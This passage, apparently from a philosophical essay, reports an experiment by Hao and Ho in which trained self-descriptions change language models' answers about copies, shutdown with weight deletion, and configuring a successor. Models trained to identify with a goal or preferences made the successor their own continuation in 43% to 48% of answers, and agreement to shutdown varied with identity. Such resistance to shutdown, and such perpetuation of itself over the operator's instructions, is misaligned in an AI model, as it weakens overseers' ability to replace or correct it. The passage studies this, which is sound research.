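The results about copies are clearer. Hao and Ho described a second system identical to the model and asked whether the two were the same individual. Untrained models almost never answered yes. Models that identified with their weights answered yes 70% of the time, those that identified with their preferences 83% of the time, and those that identified with their running process never. Hao and Ho then proposed to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to another system. Models that identified with their weights agreed 74% of the time if the other system was identical and 18% of the time if it was unrelated. Untrained models agreed 47% and 58% of the time, respectively.

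In another scenario, the models had to configure their successor. Untrained models made it their continuation in 4% of answers, and otherwise had it follow the operator's instructions. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences made it their continuation in 43% to 48% of answers.

A description of what "I" refers to can therefore change a model's stated choices, even when the description contains no wish to survive. That wish may have come from the models' earlier training on human writing, in which people usually try to avoid their own end. The new training then specified what would count as the model's end. The experiment was limited, as Hao and Ho acknowledge, because they trained each version only once and had the models choose among fixed options in imaginary situations.

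The experiment is about how a trained self-description changes behaviour, and it provides no evidence that regulation produces a self. No model monitored its own states, corrected them or was affected by the results of its decisions. The self-description came from outside and preceded the choices, which is closer to Frith's order of explanation than to Proust's. Hao and Ho say that their findings don't imply that the models have a self beyond the descriptions they produce. Yoshizawa and Kanai agree that such answers do not establish a functional self's identity.

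The results do bear on the requirement of a boundary. A cell's membrane separates it from its surroundings regardless of what anyone believes, but the same language model adopted any of five boundaries, depending on which exchanges it learned from. To test whether regulation could determine the boundary, researchers would have to leave "I" undefined, let agents spend a long time managing a resource they depend on, and see whether they came to draw the same boundary without being taught it.
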